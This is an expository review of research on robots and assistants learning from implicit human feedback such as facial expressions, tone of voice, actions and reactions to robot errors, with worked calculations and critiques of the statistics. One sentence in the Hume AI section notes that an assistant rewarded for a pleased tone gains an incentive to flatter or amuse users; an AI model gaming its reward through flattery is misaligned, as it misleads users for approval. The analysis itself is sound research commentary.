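Here m is a reward ranking, q is the reward event and x is the observer's reaction. P(m) is the ranking's probability before the event. To get P(q | x, m), the agent looks up which reward the ranking assigns to the object and takes the network's probability for that reward. It then divides the six results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

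Here are two examples with invented numbers. The taxi picks up a passenger, the observer nods, and the network outputs 0.6 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.1 for −5. Then the taxi hits a parked car, the observer frowns, and the network outputs 0.2 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.5 for −5.

| Rewards for passenger, roadblock, parked car | Start | After the nod | After the frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, −1, −5 (correct) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
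| +6, −5, −1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| −1, +6, −5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| −5, +6, −1 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| −1, −5, +6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| −5, −1, +6 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

After the nod, the correct ranking has a weight of 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10. Dividing this by 0.33, the sum over all six rankings, gives a probability of 0.30. After the frown, the weight is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and dividing by the new sum of 0.37 gives a probability of 0.41. The agent now acts on the correct ranking and heads for passengers, although it is still less than half certain of that ranking.

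The updates treat each reaction as new evidence, so if one long frown covers two collisions, the agent counts it twice. A wrong starting belief can also persist. When Cui and colleagues tried different starting beliefs on recorded reactions, the hardest to correct was 90% confidence in the second row of the table, which swaps only the two penalties. People's gestures looked much the same after a loss of 1 and a loss of 5. Even so, an agent that confuses the two penalties will still look for passengers.

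### How well it worked

The first test was within-person. The researchers held out one round from each of the 17 observers and trained the network on their other rounds. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024), and still did so without the gesture labels (p = 0.0207). On the recordings that the researchers had judged themselves, the observers it did poorly on were mostly those they had also found difficult, perhaps because some people's faces reveal little about what they think of the taxi.

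In the live test, ten new people each watched one round while the taxi adapted to their faces. The taxi scored better than a random policy in nine sessions. In seven, the reward ranking with the highest probability at the end was one that leads to optimal behaviour. If such rankings are the two that put passengers first, random guessing would pick one of them in about three sessions out of ten on average, and would do so in seven or more sessions only about 2% of the time.

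This is stronger evidence than the Amsterdam replay because the agent was learning live, but the test was informal. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and filmed them at home, without paying them or letting them practise driving the taxi. Cui and colleagues suspect that this made the results worse, since the observers had less reason to care. But friends may also have been unusually attentive or guessed the experiment's purpose.

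The task was also easier than learning a reward from nothing. The agent already knew which objects mattered and what the three rewards were, so it only had to use the faces to choose among six ways of matching rewards to objects. A household robot doesn't start with such a short list of possibilities.

In the last test, the researchers applied a network trained on the taxi game to people's reactions to a robot arm sorting rubbish. The robot earned +2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and −1 for any other object. The researchers programmed eight short runs, and fourteen of the original observers each watched seven of them. The network scored how positive each face looked throughout a run, and the researchers averaged the scores over time and then over people. The resulting ranking of the eight runs had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by actual reward (p = 0.034).

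So something the network learned about faces carried over to a different task. But the correlation is based on eight runs, and the network had already trained on the faces of everyone who watched them. Averaging across viewers also hides errors in individual readings. That averaging is useful to a company testing a robot on an audience, but not for a robot with a single owner.

Cui and colleagues compared the network with random guessing in all three tests. A tougher comparison would have been a simple rule that counts nods as approval and frowns as disapproval, since their analysis had found both informative. Without that comparison, we don't know how much the learned mapping improves on such a rule. The observers in the main experiment also had money at stake and nothing to do but watch, whereas people usually have their own tasks when a robot is working nearby.

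### Reactions during a shared game

Researchers at Yale have studied people who are busy with the task themselves. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people play an online version of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner while their webcams recorded them. In one game, the partner came over to help while enemies remained on its own side of the screen. In another, it helped only after finishing its own side. The researchers then tried to predict which behaviour each player preferred.

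Of the 194 players in the final dataset, 60% preferred the later help, 26% the earlier help, and 14% had no preference. Always guessing "later" gives a macro F1 of only 0.25. In cross-person tests, four kinds of model did better with the players' answers to a survey, and three of the four improved further with nonverbal signals:

| Model | Change from adding nonverbal signals | Survey only | Survey and nonverbal signals |
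|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | +0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | +0.03 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | +0.03 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| K-nearest neighbours | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

These gains could be partly luck, because the table shows the best score for each set of inputs. By their description, the researchers had four versions of the survey data and twenty of the nonverbal data, so combining the two gave up to 80 versions to try. The best of 80 attempts will tend to look better than the best of four even if the added information is worthless.

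Every model in the comparison used the survey, so the study also doesn't show that facial expressions could replace survey questions. The random forest's most useful input was how much players said they liked the partner's behaviour. The researchers excluded another 166 people, some because of poor internet connections or insufficient webcam footage, which suggests how often such a system might lack usable data at home.

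Adding information about the game raised the best score to 0.60. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon gives an example of why this information matters. One player looked confused and upset because she had just lost a life for the first time, not because of anything her partner was doing. A reaction mapping might have counted her expression against the partner. The observers in EMPATHIC weren't playing, so their reactions couldn't be mistaken in this way.

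Candon had started her doctorate hoping to learn from implicit feedback alone, but says in the interview that this turned out to be "just so hard". People who played a game beside a small humanoid robot could also rate it by pressing keys, but they were concentrating on the game and didn't give much feedback. So she turned to combining implicit feedback with key presses.

### Faces become less expressive

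A system that combines reactions with ratings needs recordings of both from the same people. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two such datasets. One contains 864 minutes of 72 people playing six games of Space Invaders with the humanoid robot Nao and rating it by keyboard. The other contains 160 minutes of 40 people posing for a robot photographer called Shutter and rating its actions. A reaction mapping trained on these datasets can learn from people's own ratings, whereas EMPATHIC had to assume that its participants cared about the money.

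To measure expressiveness, Candon and colleagues added up the activity of all the action units. In Space Invaders, people's faces were more active when the robot came to help in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. But the robot also behaved differently in the last two games, helping only once, after finishing its own side. Activity was also lower on the robot's third visit in game four than on its first visit in game three, even though the robot followed the same strategy in both games. This is better evidence that people react less to the same behavior as the novelty wears off.

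With the photographer, expressiveness also declined over the session, but only slightly and with a lot of variation. It rose within each series of four actions before a photograph, possibly because people were getting ready for the camera. Some of the robot's actions were jokes or requests to smile, so people in these recordings may have smiled because the robot asked them to.

If expressions fade over time, a mapping trained on people's first few minutes with a robot could wrongly classify a blank face as indifference. EMPATHIC's observers watched only three rounds of the taxi game, too few to reveal much about this. Candon and colleagues recommend models that account for how long a person has been interacting with the robot.

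### Learning from what people do

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines explicit feedback with implicit feedback from people's actions rather than their faces. A robot hands over pizza ingredients and a person assembles the pizza. If the person puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot infers that it should bring the cheese first. The person can also press one of two buttons to approve or disapprove of what the robot has just done.

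The robot assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the action they value most:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward for that action)

If cheese first is worth 1 more than sauce first and these are the only options, a person with β = 1 picks cheese 73% of the time, and a person with β = 10 picks it almost always. Reaching for the cheese is therefore stronger evidence of a preference when β is higher. The robot infers the preferences that best explain all the actions and button presses so far, much as EMPATHIC infers the reward ranking that best explains a series of facial expressions.

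In simulations, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The simulated person judged every one of the robot's actions correctly, which real people don't. The researchers then recorded 21 people who made three pizzas each, and ran the three methods on the recordings:

| Feedback | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that conflict with the person's preferences |
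|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The differences in error between the three methods weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot would do the wrong thing slightly less often with actions alone than with the combination, and this measure matters more to the person at the table.

In the 2025 interview, Candon said her team planned to add facial reactions and gestures that summer. The 2026 system doesn't include them, and her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), lists a broader range of implicit signals as a question for future research. Actions are easier to interpret than facial reactions because a person who picks up the cheese is probably going to use it, while a frown could have many causes.

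### Predicting how people rate a robot guide

Qiping Zhang, one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors, later moved from Texas to Yale and studied a harder setting, in which the person and the robot both move through a crowd. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had 60 people follow a robot through a virtual warehouse to an unknown destination while a virtual-reality headset recorded their eye and lip movements. The robot switched between driving sensibly, spinning on the spot and going the wrong way. At each switch, the simulation paused for people to rate how competent, surprising and clear in its intentions the robot had been.

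Facial expressions alone gave useful information about the ratings, but the positions and movements of the robot and the people around it were more important. Someone who looks down might be watching the robot or trying not to trip over a box. In most cases, the trained models predicted the ratings better than human judges who saw visualisations of the same data.

For people whose data the models hadn't seen, F1 more than doubled when the models only had to tell good ratings from bad ones instead of predicting a score from 1 to 5. The researchers take this as a sign that the models generalise well, but most of the improvement could come from the easier task. If all ratings were equally common, random guessing would also improve, from 0.2 to 0.5.

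*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the same recordings without using faces. Its model used only the robot's rotation, its progress towards the goal and whether the person was moving closer to it. The model reached an F1 of 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intentions, comparable to or better than earlier methods. This shows that a guide robot can predict how people perceive it fairly well without a camera pointed at anyone's face, though faces might still improve the predictions.

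Diehl and colleagues also used the model to search for the smallest change in the robot's movement that should lead to a high rating. They first specified which variables could influence which, because relying on correlations alone can be misleading. For example, if people who stand close to the robot tend to rate it highly, an ordinary predictor might favour keeping the robot close to people, even if that wouldn't change their opinion. In an online test, the changed movements raised the perceived competence of poorly rated behaviour by 83%.

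In this task, the robot's own movement data was an unusually strong alternative to facial expressions, because the bad behaviour consisted of spinning and driving away from the goal. The robot can detect both from its movements as long as it knows where the goal is. Human reactions are more useful when the robot has no record of its mistake, as with the vacuum that spreads yoghurt across the kitchen.

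Even good predictions improve a robot only when it acts on them. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) points out that earlier work used predicted competence mainly for evaluation, not to change a robot's behaviour while it was driving. EMPATHIC's ten living-room sessions in 2020 went further in this respect than most of the larger studies that followed, because the taxi changed course in response to the observer's face.

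## Tone of voice as a teaching signal for robots and voice assistants

A microphone can pick up a reaction when no camera can see the person's face, and people already talk to voice assistants and many robots. Tone matters most when the words are ambiguous. The owner of a robot vacuum might say "stop" calmly because the floor is clean, or sharply because the vacuum is about to roll through spilled yoghurt. The transcript is the same both times, but only the sharp tone suggests that the vacuum is making a mistake.

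### How software measures tone

A microphone records air pressure as a long series of positive and negative numbers. To measure how strongly someone says a word, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, average either the sizes of these numbers or their squares:

loudness = (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N|) ÷ N

energy = (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) ÷ N

If a very short recording consists of 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, its loudness is 0.2 and its energy is 0.045. If the speaker talks louder or moves closer to the microphone so that every number doubles, the loudness doubles and the energy quadruples. The two measures carry nearly the same information, and neither is enough to tell whether a speaker is angry or just close to the microphone.

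Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Software measures it by finding the interval at which the sound wave repeats, so a wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds has a pitch of 200 hertz. The hiss at the end of "yes" doesn't repeat regularly, so it has no pitch. Speaking rate is the number of syllables per second, and silent gaps between words count as pauses.

### What people do with their voices around robots

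Sanoubari, Iscen and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody for Intuitive Robotic Interface Design*, asked ten members of their team to guide a four-legged robot past cones to three coloured balls, in any way that felt natural. An operator translated their instructions into seven simple movements, such as turning left or stopping. The researchers hoped to infer these movements from transcripts of the 194 spoken commands, but most were ambiguous as text. "Nice", for example, sometimes meant "keep going" and sometimes "stop".

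In recordings of people guiding a robot, tone of voice helped to show what they meant. A quiet, drawn-out "nice… nice…" encouraged the robot to continue, while a "nice" that stepped down in pitch meant that it should stop. One person calmly told the robot to turn a bit to the left, then rushed out "left-left-left-left!" when it almost hit a cone. Another praised it with "good boy", starting high, getting louder and ending abruptly. In a reprimand such as "bad dog!", the speaker cuts off each syllable.

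These are examples, and the researchers don't report how often each pattern occurred. They could also see on video what the robot was about to hit, which may have influenced how they interpreted the tone of voice. All ten participants worked with such robots regularly, so beginners might speak differently.

In Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues' *How people talk when teaching a robot*, participants spontaneously used intensely emotional tones when talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They varied what they said according to how well the robot had done so far, and they also commented before it had finished an action. These early comments are a problem for methods such as TAMER, which divides feedback among past actions and would attribute a warning to whatever the robot did before it.

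### Kismet and Nico

Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) used Kismet, a robot head, in an early test of whether a machine could recognize praise and scolding from tone alone. Their paper, *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, draws on research into how mothers speak to babies in several languages. Praise such as "Good girl!" typically has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch, whereas scolding such as "Don't do that!" is low, loud and choppy. Mothers often use a rising pitch to get a baby's attention and a falling one to soothe.

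The researchers trained a classifier on 726 recordings of two women who often worked with Kismet. The classifier first used energy to separate soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else, then used average pitch and the variation in energy to pick out prohibitions. Praise and calls for attention were hardest to separate because both are high-pitched and loud, so the last stage used the rising and falling pitch of praise to tell them apart.

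On new recordings of the same two women, the classifier got 82% right. Five other women then spoke to Kismet in English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian, and accuracy fell to 52%. An observer rated how strongly they had expressed each message, which explains much of the drop:

| Message | Two familiar speakers | New speakers, strong | New speakers, medium | New speakers, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
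| Praise | 76% | 78% | 40% | 7% |
| Prohibition | 98% | 87% | 33% | 30% |
| Call for attention | 71% | 40% | 58% | 44% |
| Comfort | 81% | 62% | 50% | 0% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts, some of which are very small. The classifier never confused praise with prohibition, so it wouldn't have rewarded an agent for something the speaker had forbidden. When it misclassified weak messages, it usually labeled them neutral. But the women were following instructions to express praise, prohibition and so on, and everyday muttering at a robot vacuum is probably closer to the weak messages than to the strong ones.

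The experiment changed the speakers and the languages at the same time, so it doesn't show which caused more of the drop. Many of the misclassified calls for attention contained the name "Kismet", spoken with a rise and fall in pitch that the classifier labeled as praise. The classifier was also specific to female voices.

Kismet's face and posture changed with the classifier's output, and the speakers repeated themselves, often louder or at a different pitch, until the robot looked suitably pleased or sad. Such visible reactions make a robot easier to instruct, but they turn tone into explicit feedback. They could also distort the feedback, because several women felt guilty when Kismet drooped and might have scolded it less than its behavior warranted.

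Unlike Kismet, the humanoid robot Nico used praise to learn a task. In *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, Kim and Scassellati (2007) taught it to wave. Nico tried nine waves that differed in speed and size, and a person commented on each. Software compared 15 features of each comment with earlier recordings of the same person and used the three most similar recordings to classify the comment as approval or disapproval. Nico then learned the wave the person wanted through reinforcement learning. The experiment was the easiest kind of within-person test, because it involved only one speaker and the software already had recordings of that speaker's voice.

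### Does tone add anything to "yes" and "no"?

Knierim and colleagues describe an earlier robot that received a fixed reward for each word in a set, such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". They limited teachers to "yes" and "no" to test whether tone could make such rewards more precise.

Fourteen people taught an agent to carry a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs, on a grid based on the taxi game from the EMPATHIC experiments. Another 14 participants controlled the agent with arrow keys and could hear the teacher but saw only an empty grid. The teachers believed that a computer was listening. The researchers used people to control the agent because no existing algorithm could respond appropriately to tone, and because teachers in early trials seemed to use tone less when the agent followed a fixed route. They told the teachers to be as expressive as possible, as if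 talking to a two-year-old, so the tone was partly a performance, as were the facial expressions of the museum visitors who thought their expressions counted.

For 13 of the 14 teachers, "yes" and "no" differed significantly in loudness, and "no" was generally louder. Part of the difference may be due to the words themselves, since the hiss in "yes" lowers its average loudness. More importantly, a louder "no" gives the software no new information if it has already recognized the word. Tone is useful only if it conveys something the word doesn't, for example if a loud "no" indicates a worse mistake than a quiet one.

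The researchers therefore compared tone with the advantage of each move, which is the move's value minus the value of the best available move. The best move has an advantage of 0. If every step subtracts one point, a move that adds two steps to the route has an advantage of −2.

Loudness and energy were significantly correlated with advantage for only three teachers, with coefficients of 0.15, 0.25 and −0.25. Pitch was significantly correlated with it for one teacher, and the duration and repetition of words were not for any. No correlation held across the whole group.

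Even the positive correlations don't show the effect of tone alone, because the researchers multiplied each measurement by 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A teacher who said "yes" after every good move and "no" after every bad one, always at the same volume, would have produced a strong correlation. Surprisingly, the words alone didn't produce strong correlations more often, perhaps because many comments referred to an earlier or later move than the one the software paired them with.

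A second analysis separated words and tone more directly. The researchers trained two versions of TAMER on recordings of the four sessions with complete data. One used only the words. The other also compared each word's loudness, energy and pitch with the teacher's usual voice, in standard deviations, and averaged the results. If a "no" was 3 standard deviations above normal in loudness, 2 in energy and 1 in pitch, the average would be 2, and that "no" would count twice as much as one with an average of 1.

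With tone, the agent learned the best move in significantly more situations for three of the four teachers, but the average difference across all four was not significant. The improvement may not require measuring the tone of each word. Teachers said "no" more loudly, so the tone version probably gave more weight to negative feedback in general. Testing a version that counts every "no" more than every "yes" would show whether this weighting is enough to produce the improvement. Two of the three tone measurements also reflect how strongly the person spoke, so pitch had little influence on the average of the three.

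People whose jobs involved teaching or training got the agent to its goal by more direct routes (r = −0.68 between teaching experience and relative route length), although the result also depended on who was pressing the arrow keys.

### Comments during Atari games

In their other experiment, Knierim and colleagues recorded one person playing Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". The player knew that an agent would learn from both the moves and the voice. Some comments were about what had just happened and others about what was about to happen, so the researchers matched each comment with the points won from half a second before it to half a second after.

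The player's average pitch didn't differ significantly between "yes" and "no", but within each word it was related to the number of points:

| Game | Correlation of pitch and points, "yes" | Correlation of pitch and points, "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 |

A higher-pitched "yes" went with larger gains and a higher-pitched "no" with worse results, though not significantly in Ms. Pac-Man. This is better evidence for tone than the grid experiment provides, because differences between one "no" and another can't come from the word itself. But the evidence comes from a single player, who said "no" much less often than "yes", and the researchers checked several features before finding a consistent pattern only in pitch.

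They then used the comments to improve T-REX, the method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. Their addition, called contrastive audio loss (CAL), encourages the learned reward to be similar for two moments with the same word and different for moments with different words. For moments *m* and *n* with the same word, the loss is

CAL = −log[exp(similarityₘₙ ÷ tₘₙ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity ÷ t) over pairs with different words]

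similarityₘₙ = 1 ÷ (1 + |Rₘ − Rₙ|)

tₘₙ = t₀ + |pₘ − pₙ|

R is the predicted reward and p is the average pitch. The pitch differences are rescaled before use, and the constant t₀ keeps t from getting too close to zero.

Suppose the model predicts rewards of 4 and 5 for two "yes" moments, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Predicting the same reward for both would raise the similarity to 1. With a t₀ of 0.1 and a rescaled pitch difference of 0.1, t is 0.2, so this change lowers the loss by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. If the pitch difference is 0.4, t is 0.5 and the loss falls by only 1. Training therefore favors equal rewards more strongly when the player said "yes" at a similar pitch both times.

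With this loss, the score rose from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man (60%), from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders (44%) and from 679 to 704 in Seaquest (4%). Each figure is the best of three training runs, which favours methods with more variable results. In Saran and colleagues' gaze experiments, ordinary T-REX scored 967 in Ms. Pac-Man after 30 minutes of demonstrations, so recording more play may help more than recording the player's voice.

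These gains combine the effect of the words with that of the tone. Keeping t constant would have produced a version that used only the words, but Knierim and colleagues don't report one. The results give some reason to doubt that pitch was responsible for the gains. Ms. Pac-Man had the weakest correlations between pitch and points but the largest gain, while Seaquest had the strongest correlation for "no" and the smallest gain. With only three games, this could be a coincidence.

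### Hume AI's voice models

A voice assistant with many users could collect vocal reactions on a much larger scale. The start-up Hume AI announced EVI, an assistant that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction", in *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* (2024). Alan Cowen, the company's chief executive at the time, criticized existing AI for relying on superficial human ratings and wanted it to learn from "proxies of human happiness" instead. According to Hume AI's *The empathic conversational AI toolkit*, EVI is optimized for satisfaction through "reinforcement learning for human expression".

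Neither document explains which reactions count, how the software converts them into a reward, or how much they improve the assistant, so readers cannot judge whether the approach works. If a pleased tone is the reward, the assistant also has an incentive to flatter or amuse people.

Hume AI's descriptions of later work put more emphasis on ratings. In *Introducing EVI 3*, Cowen says the company used reinforcement learning to improve the "preferred qualities" of the assistant's voice, but he doesn't mention users' reactions. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* describes a reward based on recordings labelled by human raters. The company's benchmark, described in *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, draws on more than a million ratings. These documents describe only explicit feedback, though the company may also train on users' reactions. eWeek reported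 in *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) that Cowen and several engineers moved to Google DeepMind in January 2026 as part of a licensing agreement.

Hume AI claims that tone adds information to words. Its *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a model that made 2.8 times fewer errors than a language-only model when judging the quality of customer-service calls. The calls came from one company, and the ratio alone doesn't show the error rates, which could have fallen from 28% to 10% or from 2.8% to 1%.

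According to Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ*, a high emotion score for amusement means that listeners would probably hear amusement in the voice, not that the speaker is amused. The scores are less stable for single words than for whole sentences, which is a drawback if the feedback is a brief "no". EVI 3 supports only English and Spanish, and the newer EVI 4-mini supports eleven languages, but the FAQ gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

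The company tested EVI 3's understanding of emotion with acted speech. Participants asked the same question, such as "Can you tell what emotion is in my voice?", while acting out one of nine emotions, then rated how well the assistant had recognized it. EVI 3 received higher ratings than GPT-4o for eight of the nine. Keeping the words the same helps isolate tone, but people acting out anger for a test want the listener to notice it, whereas an annoyed customer may try to stay polite. Neither this test nor the Kismet experiment compared acted with spontaneous speech, so they don't show how much accuracy would drop when the speech is spontaneous.

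### Rewards for the assistant's own tone

Several recent systems use tone to train or evaluate spoken dialogue models, but they score the machine's voice rather than use the user's tone as feedback. *WavReward* (2025) scores both what a model says and how it says it. It outperformed GPT-4o's audio version by 21 points at scoring content and by 39 points at scoring dialogues in which the user asked for a particular emotion.

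*SDiaReward* (2026) also takes the preceding conversation into account, including its sound. If a user sounds upset, a cheerful reply could get a lower score than a calm one. Here the user's tone is part of the situation the assistant has to respond to. To use tone as implicit feedback, a developer would have to consider how the user sounds after the reply. Even then, someone who has lost a suitcase may sound just as upset after a helpful answer as after a useless one, so the change in tone would probably be more informative than the tone itself.

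*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a useful way to separate tone from words. The system generates several spoken versions of the same text and measures how closely the emotion in each matches a human recording. It then labels the closest version as preferred and the most distant as rejected, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO, the method used for the IFLLM chatbots. For example, if three versions of "I'm sorry to hear that" have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the first and last form a pair if their gap of 0.5 exceeds a set threshold. Because the words are identical, the model can learn only from the difference in delivery.

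Developers could apply the same idea to users' reactions by comparing assistant replies that people answered with the same words, such as "okay, thanks", in different tones. If the warmer "okay, thanks" usually followed the reply that users rated higher, tone would provide information that a transcript leaves out.

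## People's reactions to a faulty coffee robot in a public hallway

In the laboratory, researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed an alarm that detects robot arms' errors from people's reactions. They then put an arm in a university hallway to make coffee for passers-by and recorded what people did when it made mistakes.

### An alarm based on facial movements

In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people guided a robot arm with their hands to teach it to unpack boxes of pasta. Their teaching had no effect because the researchers had programmed every movement in advance, including one in which the arm dropped a box. Software measured the intensity of 17 facial action units three times a second, and a small neural network classified each measurement as showing a reaction to an error or not.

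To avoid alarms caused by a twitch, the system adds up its last 11 judgements, which cover 3.67 seconds. A judgement of "no error" counts as 0, and a judgement of "error" counts as the network's confidence, up to 1. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 6. A twitch that lasts for two judgements adds at most 2. If the network is 80% confident throughout a real reaction, the total passes 6 after eight judgements, or about 2.7 seconds.

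The researchers tested the alarm on the pasta task with a cross-person test, then on five new people whose robot sorted pipes and made different kinds of errors:

| | Unpacking pasta, 19 people | Sorting pipes, 5 new people |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 0 of 19 | 4 of 15 |
| False alarms per trial | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Typical delay | 3.25 s | 5.98 s |

In both tasks, a little over 60% of the alarms were right. The trials lasted about a minute, which works out to one false alarm every two to four minutes. All the false alarms came from reactions to something else the robot had done, such as putting an object down correctly. People made similar faces when the robot placed a pipe in a bin and when it hit the bin with the pipe, and Stiber and colleagues conclude that the algorithm needs context to tell these events apart.

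The first column also leaves out four of the 23 people. Two showed no visible reaction to the dropped box, and the alarm missed both errors. The other two reacted to almost everything the robot did, and the alarm gave two false alarms in each of their trials.

*On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) combined these recordings with others from assembly and cooking tasks, for a total of 73 people and 126 errors. People's faces visibly reacted to 79.53% of the errors, so even a perfect system for reading faces would have missed about a fifth of them. The researchers therefore recommend using reactions alongside other ways of detecting errors, such as the robot's own sensors and reports from users.

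In January 2025, the group tested reaction-based detection in a working robot that helped people assemble something. One version detected its errors from several kinds of reaction, and the other waited for people to report them. The first version detected errors better, and participants rated it more favourably as a teammate and preferred how it handled mistakes. But people in a laboratory can't easily walk off or get absorbed in their phones, as Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signal or 'Noise'*, their report on the coffee robot.

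### Three weeks of coffee

The robot arm put a capsule and a cup in a coffee machine, pressed the button and delivered the drink on a turntable. It ran six hours a day for about three weeks, without a researcher watching. People ordered on a touch screen, where they also agreed to take part in the study. The robot spoke to them only to warn them if they put a hand in its way.

The researchers programmed the robot to make occasional errors, such as leaving out the capsule or failing to pick up the finished coffee. It corrected these itself so that people got the drink they had paid for. It also made unplanned errors, which it didn't correct. 49 people took part in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. They experienced 43 errors across 25 of the interactions. The analysis excludes people who approached the robot but didn't order, so it probably underrepresents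 the least interested people.

Two researchers annotated the recordings and found a reaction to 42 of the 43 errors (97.67%). The laboratory rate was lower, at 79.53%, but it includes only facial movements. The hallway rate also includes speaking, leaning in and picking up a cup for the robot.

### Reacting to an error is not the same as revealing it

The annotators knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction afterwards. A robot has to infer the error from the reaction, which is much harder if people also react when nothing is wrong. Stiber and colleagues didn't test a detector on the recordings, but they report how often each behaviour followed an error and how often it appeared at other times.

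Smiling followed 60% of the errors, or 26 of them. It also appeared outside errors in 62% of the interactions, or 24 of them. A robot that treated every smile as an alarm would therefore have caught 26 errors and raised at least 24 false alarms, so at most 52% of its alarms would have been right. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other behaviours:

| Behaviour | Errors that it followed | Interactions where it appeared outside errors | Correct alarms, at most |
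|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% | 52% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% | 56% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% | 31% |
| Walking away | 7% | 10% | 43% |
| Shaking the head | 9% | 3% | 80% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% | 91% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% | 100% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% | 100% |

Smiling is the most common facial reaction, but by itself it is almost useless for detecting a fault. Cui and colleagues found much the same with observers of the taxi game. Shock, grimaces and physical help are far more informative.

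The ratios between the two middle columns are only a rough guide, because one column counts errors and the other counts interactions. The first reaction to an error lasted 9.48 seconds on average, while an interaction lasted more than five minutes, which left much more time for unrelated smiles. Smiles may well have been more frequent per minute after errors, but a robot that is switched on for the whole interaction has to deal with the unrelated smiles too.

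The zero counts are also less certain than they seem, because a behaviour that appears in 5% of error-free situations would be absent from all 39 interactions about one time in seven. Each of the clear signals followed only a minority of errors. The paper doesn't report how often shock, grimacing, freezing and helping occurred together, so in total they could have followed anywhere from 19 errors to all 42 that drew a reaction.

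People can notice a robot's mistake in conversation but barely show it. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people discuss recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted them or said something irrelevant. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake, so the researchers knew which errors they had noticed. When tested on people it had not been trained on, the best model that used faces had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same method could recognise confusion when people showed it clearly, with an AUC of 0.78 on short internet videos of confused people.

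Human judges did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips of the conversations and classified 56% correctly, although always answering "no mistake" would have been right for 70%. They also didn't agree with one another. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have contributed to this, since people who are about to report a mistake have less need to frown. An odd remark about a recipe is also easier to ignore than a missing cup, so people may react more visibly to a coffee robot's mistakes than these results suggest.

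### Posture and physical help

Cameras can often detect posture from further away than facial expressions, and posture remains visible when someone turns away or holds up a phone. Leaning in was the most common change in posture in the hallway, occurring after 47% of errors, but it was also one of the least specific, because people also leaned in to watch the robot work normally. Leaning in mainly signals attention. Stiber and colleagues suggest that once the robot has another reason to suspect an error, it could use leaning in together with gaze to find out which object is involved.

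Freezing seems more useful because it never appeared outside errors, but it followed only six errors. Walking away was slightly more common when nothing was wrong. Someone who leaves may have given up on the robot, or may trust it to finish the coffee alone.

Physical help was the most useful movement. It followed 19 errors and never appeared at other times. It could also show the robot what to do next, since someone who puts a cup under the coffee machine indicates both the error and how to fix it. The robot already had software that paused the arm when a hand entered its workspace, so treating that event as a possible sign of an error would need little new equipment.

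The robot couldn't recognise help, though, and sometimes people helped in the wrong way and caused another error. People also help only after they have noticed the problem and decided to act, so their help is closer to a correction than to an involuntary reaction like a wince.

### Most people react quickly, but some take minutes

Reactions in the hallway began an average of 18.81 seconds after the error became visible, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. In the combined laboratory recordings, the average was 3.00 seconds and the standard deviation was 3.30 seconds.

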